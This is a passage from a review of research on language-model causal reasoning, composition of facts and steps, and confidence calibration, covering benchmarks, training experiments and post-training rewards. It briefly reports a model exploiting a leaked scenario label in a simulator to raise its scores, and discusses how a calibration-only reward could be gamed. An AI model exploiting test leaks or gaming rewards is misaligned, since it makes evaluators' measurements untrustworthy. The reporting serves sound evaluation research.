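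Safety refusals also help explain Claude Fable 5.1's rise from fifth place to second. They left some questions unanswered on the realistic exam, but the researchers excluded stories the model had refused from the harder exam.

### When the observations are biased

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that their data are misleading. The agent must design a drone by dividing protection among seven components. It can fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches, and it sees damage only on those that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives away the drone's position, so survivors tend to have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drone less likely to survive. In the other family, a hidden mission zone determines both altitude and electromagnetic interference. Interference destroys drones, but altitude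 looks like the cause. Some scenarios add measurement noise, and at least one changes the conditions between the test flights and the final mission of 1,000 drones.

The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52% for random designs and 78–85% for the best possible designs. When the researchers removed the selection bias, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Language-model judges gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions, so most of the good designs came from trial and error. However, the judges agreed less about causal reasoning than about anything else they scored.

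The gap to the optimum may overstate the causal failure. If an agent splits its 200 drones into ten batches of 20, a design with a true survival rate of 70% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}}\approx0.10$$

in each batch. Ten points is about the distance between the best model and the lower end of the optimum, so two batches often can't tell a good design from the best one. An agent could instead reason about the mechanism, which is what the game is meant to reward, but an investigator who suspected the antenna would still need enough flights to confirm it. The optimum comes from full knowledge of the causal model, and the reported baselines are all simple. It is therefore less informative than the scripts in the other benchmarks, which had to work from data as the agents did.

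An early version of the simulator revealed the scenario's label, and DeepSeek V4 Pro inferred from "env_shift" that conditions would change. Access to the label raised survival by 18.5 points on average in the affected trials. Chen and colleagues removed it before collecting their main results. They tested no model newer than the GPT-5.5 generation, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

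### Why the rankings disagree

The other three benchmarks share enough models for a rough comparison:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal Discovery Bench*, nonlinear (8 models without guidance) | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| *ACED*, repairs (12 models) | 1st | 2% accepted | not tested |
| *ACED*, questions (17 models) | 13th | 3rd | not tested |
| *CausalDS*, realistic exam (12 models) | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
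| *CausalDS*, hard exam (12 models) | 4th | 6th | 2nd |

A record of a model's actions can reveal things that its answer to a written question can't. In the linear tasks of *Causal Discovery Bench*, the two weakest of six models gathered conclusive experimental evidence on only 2% and 5% of the candidate causes, yet named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of cases. Scoring only the answers would count those cases as successful investigations. The record also shows whether a model holds $B$ fixed when the prompt doesn't mention doing so.

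The final score is much harder to interpret, because an agent can understand the difference between observing and intervening and still fail because it uses poor statistics, loses its notes or chooses its experiments badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in the nonlinear tasks, where it ran more controlled experiments than any other model. But it repaired almost none of the failing systems in *ACED*, where testing all 25 controls one at a time would exceed the limit of 15 experiments. Success in *ACED* depends on choosing which few controls to test and then finding the right dose, and a model that knows how to run a controlled experiment may still do both badly.

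## Tests of combining facts and steps, with and without written reasoning

An agent that plans experiments needs many abilities at once, so it is hard to trace its failures to any one of them. Tests of composition are narrower, and they differ mainly in whether the model may write out its reasoning before answering.

### Early results on facts and multiplication

In 2022, Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap with questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and added translation and arithmetic tasks. In one task, the model has to find the opposite of an English word and translate that opposite into Spanish. The prompt gives ten solved examples, and all but the reasoning models answer without writing out their reasoning first.

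| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 with written reasoning | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini with written reasoning | 49% → 18% |

The gap narrows as models get larger, but by less and less. It was no smaller in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters than in the version with 70 billion. Written reasoning also narrows the gap, though Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed only 2,000 tokens of it, which may have cut some attempts short. The gap also varies widely by task, from 20% to 100% in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, so figures from tests with different tasks can't be compared directly.

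Earlier models did even worse on longer procedures. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of problems right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, which by hand takes nine single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. They also tested logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem in which the model picks numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking any two that are next to each other. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to near zero as the problems grew.

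To test whether the models just needed more training, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every intermediate step didn't fix this, and neither did continuing the training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

They concluded that the models match pieces of problems they have seen instead of applying a general procedure. The problems a model got right shared more partial calculations with its training data than the ones it got wrong. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Parts of a product are also easy to guess without the full procedure, since the last digit of 347 × 26, for example, depends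 only on 7 × 6.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that the weakness may be inherent to transformers, but they also note that transformers can in principle express all three tasks. Their experiments therefore show that this training didn't teach GPT-3 a general procedure, but they don't show whether other training could.

### How much a model can do in a single pass

In 2024 tests, GPT-4o combined facts 7.6% of the time without written steps, but the best models now do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that link facts through numbers, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. Training text is unlikely to mention both ends of such a chain together, and always guessing the most common answer would score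 below 5%.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Unlike compositionality gaps, these plain accuracies include failures due to missing facts. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro is unusually good at remembering award winners, who appear in many of the questions. Gemini's result is also less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it by starting the model's answer for it, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model still did some hidden reasoning.

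The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts that added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% with two facts and 18% with three. The extra tokens give the network more positions to compute in parallel, though they contain no information and add no layers.

In another experiment, Greenblatt put all the necessary facts into the prompt as lookup tables and repeated the problem several times. Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly, and chains of four more than 75% of the time. So the model can do four lookups in a row in a single pass. This suggests that how a model stores and retrieves facts clearly matters, though depth could still play a part, because recalling a fact from the weights may use more layers than finding it in a table. Training experiments support this too. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*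 (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts from fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

Models combine facts more easily when they can retrieve them in parallel. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. One test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, number 82, and the model can't look it up until it has done the addition. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

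Greenblatt also measured single-pass ability on easy mathematics problems, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025). The measure is a time horizon: how long a problem has to take a person before the model's chance of solving it falls to 50%. One fits a curve to the results, such as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. For Opus 4.5 the horizon was 3.5 minutes, and across successive models it had doubled about every nine months. At that rate it would grow 2.5-fold in a year, to about nine minutes by December 2026.

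A language model estimated the human times, so the 3.5 minutes is rough. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that doubled every time estimate would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. Horizons are far longer with written reasoning and tools. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives 4 hours 49 minutes for the same model, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. That is about 80 times the 3.5-minute horizon, though METR used different tasks.

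This growth isn't clear evidence that scale improves performance, because newer models also differ in their data and training. On the chains of facts, Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even models with written reasoning fail completely once a puzzle gets complex enough. They used puzzles whose size they could vary, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs it takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so five discs need 31 and ten need 1,023.

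Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to near zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that the design of the test caused many of these failures. In river crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that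 long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi takes 41,000 tokens with 12 discs and 82,000 with 13, while the limit was 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that they did so "to avoid making this too long".

Both objections are correct, and the revised paper leaves out the unsolvable crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs. But the objections don't explain the main result. An eight-disc solution takes 255 moves and only about 2,550 tokens, yet the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. In river crossing, most models failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

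Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the method, which fits the finding that supplying it didn't help. Both results suggest that the difficulty lay in carrying out hundreds of moves. A program is enough for a user who needs the puzzle solved, but Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can follow the steps itself.

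Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the output limit by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. Yet it reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a model will fail.

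All these results are from models of early or mid 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do on the same puzzles.

### How errors add up, and what checking changes

Long solutions are hard because each added step is another chance to make an error. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. A model that is right 99% of the time on each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

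| Discs | Moves | No error, at 99% per move | No error, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively 0 | 1.7% |

The puzzle results don't quite follow this pattern. If a model had a constant error rate and made its first mistake around move 40 on average, it would get each move right about 97.5% of the time and solve the five-disc puzzle only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, so its errors must depend on the puzzle as well as on the number of moves. R1 collapsed even when Shojaee and colleagues had it always pick the most probable token, so random choice of tokens isn't the main cause of failure.

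The calculation also assumes that no error ever gets fixed. Dziri and colleagues included recovery in their own analysis. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a new error at each step and $c$ the chance that a step puts an earlier error right. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

$$s_n=(1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

which settles at $c/(c+\epsilon)$ in the long run. They argue that $c$ is tiny in tasks like multiplication, where a wrong intermediate number leads to the right answer only by luck. But a model that looks for its mistakes can raise it a great deal.

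| Chance per step of repairing an earlier error ($\epsilon$ = 1%) | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% | 90% |

Even a modest ability to repair errors therefore stops the decline. The model has to make the repairs before it gives its final answer, because a single illegal move in the final list counts as failure in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

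A proof checker goes further and rejects any finished proof that contains an invalid step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirming that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

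Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations (such as definitions and lemmas) on which the theorems depend and found no errors. If each declaration had independently had a 99.999% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would have been about one in three million. The proof shows that errors need not accumulate over a very long argument if a program checks every step and the model can try again.

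The finished code doesn't show how reliable Claude is without the checker, because it contains none of the rejected attempts. Claude also had expert help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the work took months of repeated guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The number of lines isn't a good measure of how much composition the theorem requires, because a version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

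A proof checker can't ensure that a series of valid steps will reach the goal. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, they usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. In the Riemann proof, Claude and Alpöge had to decide where the argument should go.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Most tasks have no proof checker, so it matters how reliably a model gets simple steps right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

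The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that four answers to each of the four variants, 16 in all, are correct. For a question with $c$ right answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

$$\frac{c}{6}\times\frac{c-1}{5}\times\frac{c-2}{4}\times\frac{c-3}{3}$$

and the family's score is the product over its four questions. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but the family's score is only $(5\times4\times3\times2)/(6\times5\times4\times3)$, or one third. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%.

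This is better than independent errors would produce, though Kelly and colleagues present it as a serious lack of reliability. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The best models must therefore make most of their mistakes on a few questions and get the rest right nearly every time. A long task that avoids the steps a model tends to get wrong can go much better than the earlier $p^n$ calculation suggests. If the task includes one of those steps, trying again may not help.

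People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people attempted the original question in each family, and their individual accuracy was 90.8%. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions (63%). The selection favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved and that at least one earlier model had sometimes got wrong. The human figures don't measure consistency in the same way as one model answering four times, because each of the four answers came from a different person.

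The exam provides more evidence about single steps than about combining them. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers, and only two of the 136 families test multi-step logical deduction. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbol questions.

### Reasoning steps in clinical records

Questions about medical records are a more practical test of combining facts. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, sorted 301 questions written by clinicians by the number of reasoning steps they seem to need. Listing a patient's allergies takes one step, deciding whether a patient qualifies for extra breast cancer screening takes three, and summarising all the specialist consultations takes four or more.

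| Accuracy | One step | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |

Basu attributes the decline to the difficulty of composition and concludes that extended thinking doesn't remove it. But the models got only about a third of the questions right even when they had to find a single fact (first column), so most of their failures there had nothing to do with combining facts. If each step of a longer question failed independently at the same rate, Sonnet 4.6 would get about 9% of two-step questions and 1% of four-step questions right. It did much better than that, so the labels don't seem to give the number of separate steps that can each go wrong.

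Missing information is a more likely cause of many errors. The models saw at most 8,000 characters of each record, and their most common error was to leave the question unanswered or give an irrelevant reply. Basu argues against this explanation for two reasons. A word-matching check found that evidence was no less available for the longer questions, and the decline persisted when Sonnet 4.6 saw 32,000 characters. But a summary of every consultation requires all the relevant passages, and finding some matching words doesn't show that every passage is there.

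The test of extended thinking was also weak, because Sonnet 4.6 could use 3,000 tokens but wrote only 70 to 136 on average. OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort and a small version of R1 showed the same decline, which is better evidence that reasoning doesn't remove it, though they worked from the same records. Instructing Sonnet 4.6 to reason in four explicit steps lowered its accuracy from 24.6% to 19.3%. It also cut made-up or contradictory facts from 9.6% of answers to 0.3%, but omissions rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. A follow-up would need to ask for each fact on its own first, as Press and colleagues did, to separate failures to combine facts from missing facts.

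## Experiments that change training or network design and measure what improves

Comparisons between released models rarely show what causes a performance gap, because the models usually differ in size, data, network design and post-training. In a training experiment, researchers isolate a possible cause by building models that differ in one respect, such as whether certain facts ever appear together in the training data, and checking whether the results differ too.

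Retraining a frontier model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so these controlled experiments use smaller models. The largest has 30 billion parameters, and several have under a billion and were trained only on invented facts. The experiments can show that a factor is able to create or close a gap, but not how much it contributes to the gap in a leading commercial model.

### Facts a model has never seen in combination

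Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people for *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Each has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. Short biographies state each fact separately, in five different wordings. The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. Only the exposed group appears in additional text that combines two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. Each person's friend and enemy come from that person's own group, so a held-out person is never the middle link in an exposed person's combination.

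The researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks on this text from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, and tested them on everyone else in a single pass. Without any combined text, a network correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions during fine-tuning hardly helped. Networks with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all stayed at 1% on two-hop questions about held-out people, though that range is too narrow to show much about the effect of scale.

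The researchers then added combined text to pretraining in nine formats. Some used ordinary sentences and others used triples, which list a subject, a relation and an object. Only some of the formats named the middle person.

| Combined text about exposed people | Exposed, two facts | Held-out, one fact | Held-out, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2% | 89% | 2% |
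| Sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Triples that leave the name out | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, both with and without the name | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Naming the middle person did not help by itself, probably because the test questions leave the name out and the network had never been trained to find it. Even the best format taught only two-step combinations. On questions that needed three facts, accuracy stayed around 1% for exposed people as well.

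Combined text made up 70% of each training batch, and the networks forgot many single facts about held-out people, so some two-hop failures in the held-out column could come from missing facts. A replication with a Llama-style network removes this doubt. With triples that left the name out, it answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people and 1% of two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people.

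### Why practice on some facts doesn't carry over to others

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a similar boundary with much longer training. They gave an eight-layer transformer 20 invented facts about each of 2,000 entities, along with two-hop examples built from 95% of those facts. After about 14,000 steps, it answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9.2% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy was close to perfect on new combinations of the facts used in the two-hop examples, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the other 5% of facts was still zero after two million steps.

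They explain the delay by how much each solution must store. The main run had 7.2 two-hop examples for each individual fact, so a network that memorises everything must store 8.2 items per fact. One that has learned the rule needs at most two copies of each fact, one for each step. Training finds the memorised solution first, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then slowly favours the solution that stores less.

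If this is right, a higher ratio of examples to facts should shorten the delay before the network generalizes, because it makes memorising less efficient. The delay did shorten, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. More data at the same ratio did not change how well it generalized. Larger networks needed fewer steps but reached the same limit.

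The two-copy solution also explains why some facts never transferred. Nothing in training pushes the network to store a second copy of a fact that has never served as a second step. When the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, the same kind of network could do both lookups in parallel. One copy of each fact was then enough, and the network generalized to held-out facts. This fits Greenblatt's result that recent models add two remembered numbers much more reliably than they follow a chain.

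Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be exposed to combinations of facts to give two-hop answers in a single pass, but Venuto and Venuto (2026) found an exception in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They used an eight-layer transformer of the same design on a smaller world of 200 entities. The second lookup in their two-hop questions always happens at the same position, so they added an extra copy of each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder token that moved the fact into that position. Accuracy on combinations of the held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect, even though those facts still never appeared in a two-hop example.

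With the placeholder method, nothing transferred when only the held-out facts had the extra copies. When the researchers removed all two-hop examples, the network didn't learn to combine even the practised facts. It apparently had to learn the rule on some facts and then be trained on the others in the same form.

So the gap in this setting is a limit of training, since the standard design can represent a general solution and ordinary training can find it given suitable data. The repair would be hard to copy in natural text, where the second step of a question has no fixed position. Ordinary text states the same fact in many contexts, which might have a similar effect, but five wordings per fact were not enough in the experiment with invented people.

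### Networks that run the same layers more than once

Another fix changes the network so that it runs the same layers twice. If the problem is that later layers lack a copy of the facts, this lets both steps use the same copy. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved results on held-out facts. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network that generalized to all combinations once its upper and lower halves shared weights.

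Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this idea on longer chains. Standard transformers struggled with new combinations and with chains longer than those in training. Networks that looped through the same layers handled both, and could follow longer chains when they ran more loops at test time. But too many loops made the answers worse, which limited how long the chains could get.

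In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped transformer fitted its training examples perfectly after 3,000 passes through the data but still combined facts imperfectly, especially outside the training distribution. It had already found the middle fact before the second loop began, and the same layers had learned to recall every individual fact, so the failure can't be explained entirely by the second loop lacking a copy of the facts. The researchers tested whether the second loop had trouble using the first loop's result because that result differed too much from an ordinary input token. According to Venuto and Venuto's summary, their modified network, which addresses this mismatch, generalizes better.

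*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) comes closest to changing only one factor. It compares BERT, an early transformer, with ALBERT, a version whose layers share one set of weights. Each problem is a chain of symbols in which every symbol's value depends on the one before, and the steps appear in shuffled order. Both models learned chains of four. On longer chains, BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth steps, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the fifth if it had at least six layers.

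Sharing weights lets the model reuse a step, but it also leaves far fewer separate weights in which to memorise answers, and either effect could explain the improvement. Weight sharing also wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers taught several related tasks one after another, both models failed on problems that combined them. Training on data that mixed the tasks fixed this for ALBERT but not for BERT, which had already learned a shortcut.

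Written reasoning gives a standard transformer something similar to a loop, because whatever the model writes passes through all the layers again.

### Post-training that helps or harms composition

These experiments concern what a network learns from scratch, while *Composition Collapse* examines what post-training adds to models that already know the facts. Its main benchmark has 390 questions about the order and timing of historical events, such as which of two came first. A question's depth is the number of facts it needs, from 2 to 11. A case is included only if the model passes the paraphrase check on each fact and also answers each sub-question correctly in isolation. If it then gets the full question wrong, the case counts as a composition failure.

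| Model | Type of post-training | Stability of single facts | Failures at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human preferences | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

The three models recall the facts about equally well but differ widely in how often they combine them. However, the samples are tiny. A model with a true failure rate of 16% would get 17 out of 17 right about 5% of the time, so the top two rows may not differ at all. The evidence for a gap between the top and bottom rows is stronger. If both models were equally likely to fail, all nine failures would come from DeepHermes-3 by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the two also come from different base models, so the type of post-training may not be the reason for the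 gap.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions, at depths 2 and 4, with the same training budget. One copy imitated correct answers, one imitated written reasoning followed by the answer, and one learned by reinforcement. In the reinforcement method, the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

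| Training | Failures at depth 2 | Failures at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Imitating answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Knowledge of single facts barely changed in any copy, so the gain from reinforcement learning must come from how the model uses those facts. Imitating someone else's reasoning may even have made composition worse, but a difference of seven points is weak evidence, because the paper gives both 24.1% and 30.8% as the depth-4 failure rate for one of the reinforcement runs.

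The researchers then varied which depths the model practised.

| Depths in reinforcement training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6, larger budget | 0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, larger budget | 0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

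At depth 4, the training cut failures by 45 to 62 percentage points. At depth 8, it had little effect until depth-8 questions were added to the training, which cut failures by half. The network was evidently capable of doing better at depth 8, but training on shorter questions wasn't enough. The same method worked on Llama 3 8B, where depth-4 failures fell to 17.9%. The benchmark uses only 79 facts, so testing on new events would help show whether the model learned a general skill or got used to this material.

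Depth is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. At depth 4, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which events followed a given one, but 92.9% of those that required putting events in order.

Many of the failures came from writing too little. The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, so it never tested a pure single pass. When Qwen3-8B could write up to 16,000 tokens, it fixed 13 of 18 failures at depth 4, 7 of 10 at depth 6 and 3 of 4 at depth 8. That is 70–75% at each depth, though there were only 32 cases in total. Failure rates then stayed between 19% and 29% and did not clearly rise with depth.

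Recalling the facts was not the only problem. In a separate test, the researchers put invented facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases but still failed the full question in most of them. The paper reports a failure rate of 88.9%, although its results for the five task types add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

All the models in these comparisons have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The results show that the choice of post-training can matter a great deal at that size, but they are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

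### How post-training changes confidence

Researchers have suspected for longer that post-training harms calibration. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), the base model's token probabilities were well calibrated, but those of the post-trained version, which had also learned from human preferences, were less so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite that report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. They also cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

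Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not reward or penalize a model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two paragraphs of evidence, and then asked the model for its confidence. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
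|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with plain RLVR (middle row) must have claimed near-certainty about almost everything. A model that always states 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, with an ECE of 0.37 if it is right 63.0% of the time and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. These are the numbers in the table. Calibration appears to improve on HotpotQA and worsen elsewhere, but the improvement on HotpotQA came from answering more questions correctly.

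### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

The bottom row comes from Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, a right answer earns $1-0.09=0.91$ and a wrong one earns $-0.49$, for an average of $0.7\times0.91-0.3\times0.49=0.49$. If it states 100%, the average is $0.7\times1-0.3\times1=0.40$, and if it states 50%, the average is 0.45. In general, for a chance $p$ of being right,

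$$\text{average reward}=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A model rewarded only for calibration could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer scores 0, while any honest attempt with some chance of success scores more on average. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for suitably bounded scoring rules but not for the logarithmic one. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at even odds would score $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$ on average, which is worse than the absurd answer's 0.

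RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, which made the task easier because a model could learn to lower its confidence whenever evidence was missing. That cue helps little on trivia questions. On the six other datasets, ECE was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

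RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the plain RLVR model the analysis prompt, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without any analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

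Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a single confidence value has to serve two purposes. Before the model starts to reason, it should estimate how often the model would solve the problem. Afterwards, it should estimate whether this particular answer is right. Their method, CALIBER, trains the model to give both estimates. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, training moves the first estimate towards 60% in all ten, and the second towards 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other four.

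They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and compared several rewards under the same procedure. These are the results for the larger model, using the estimate it gives after reasoning:

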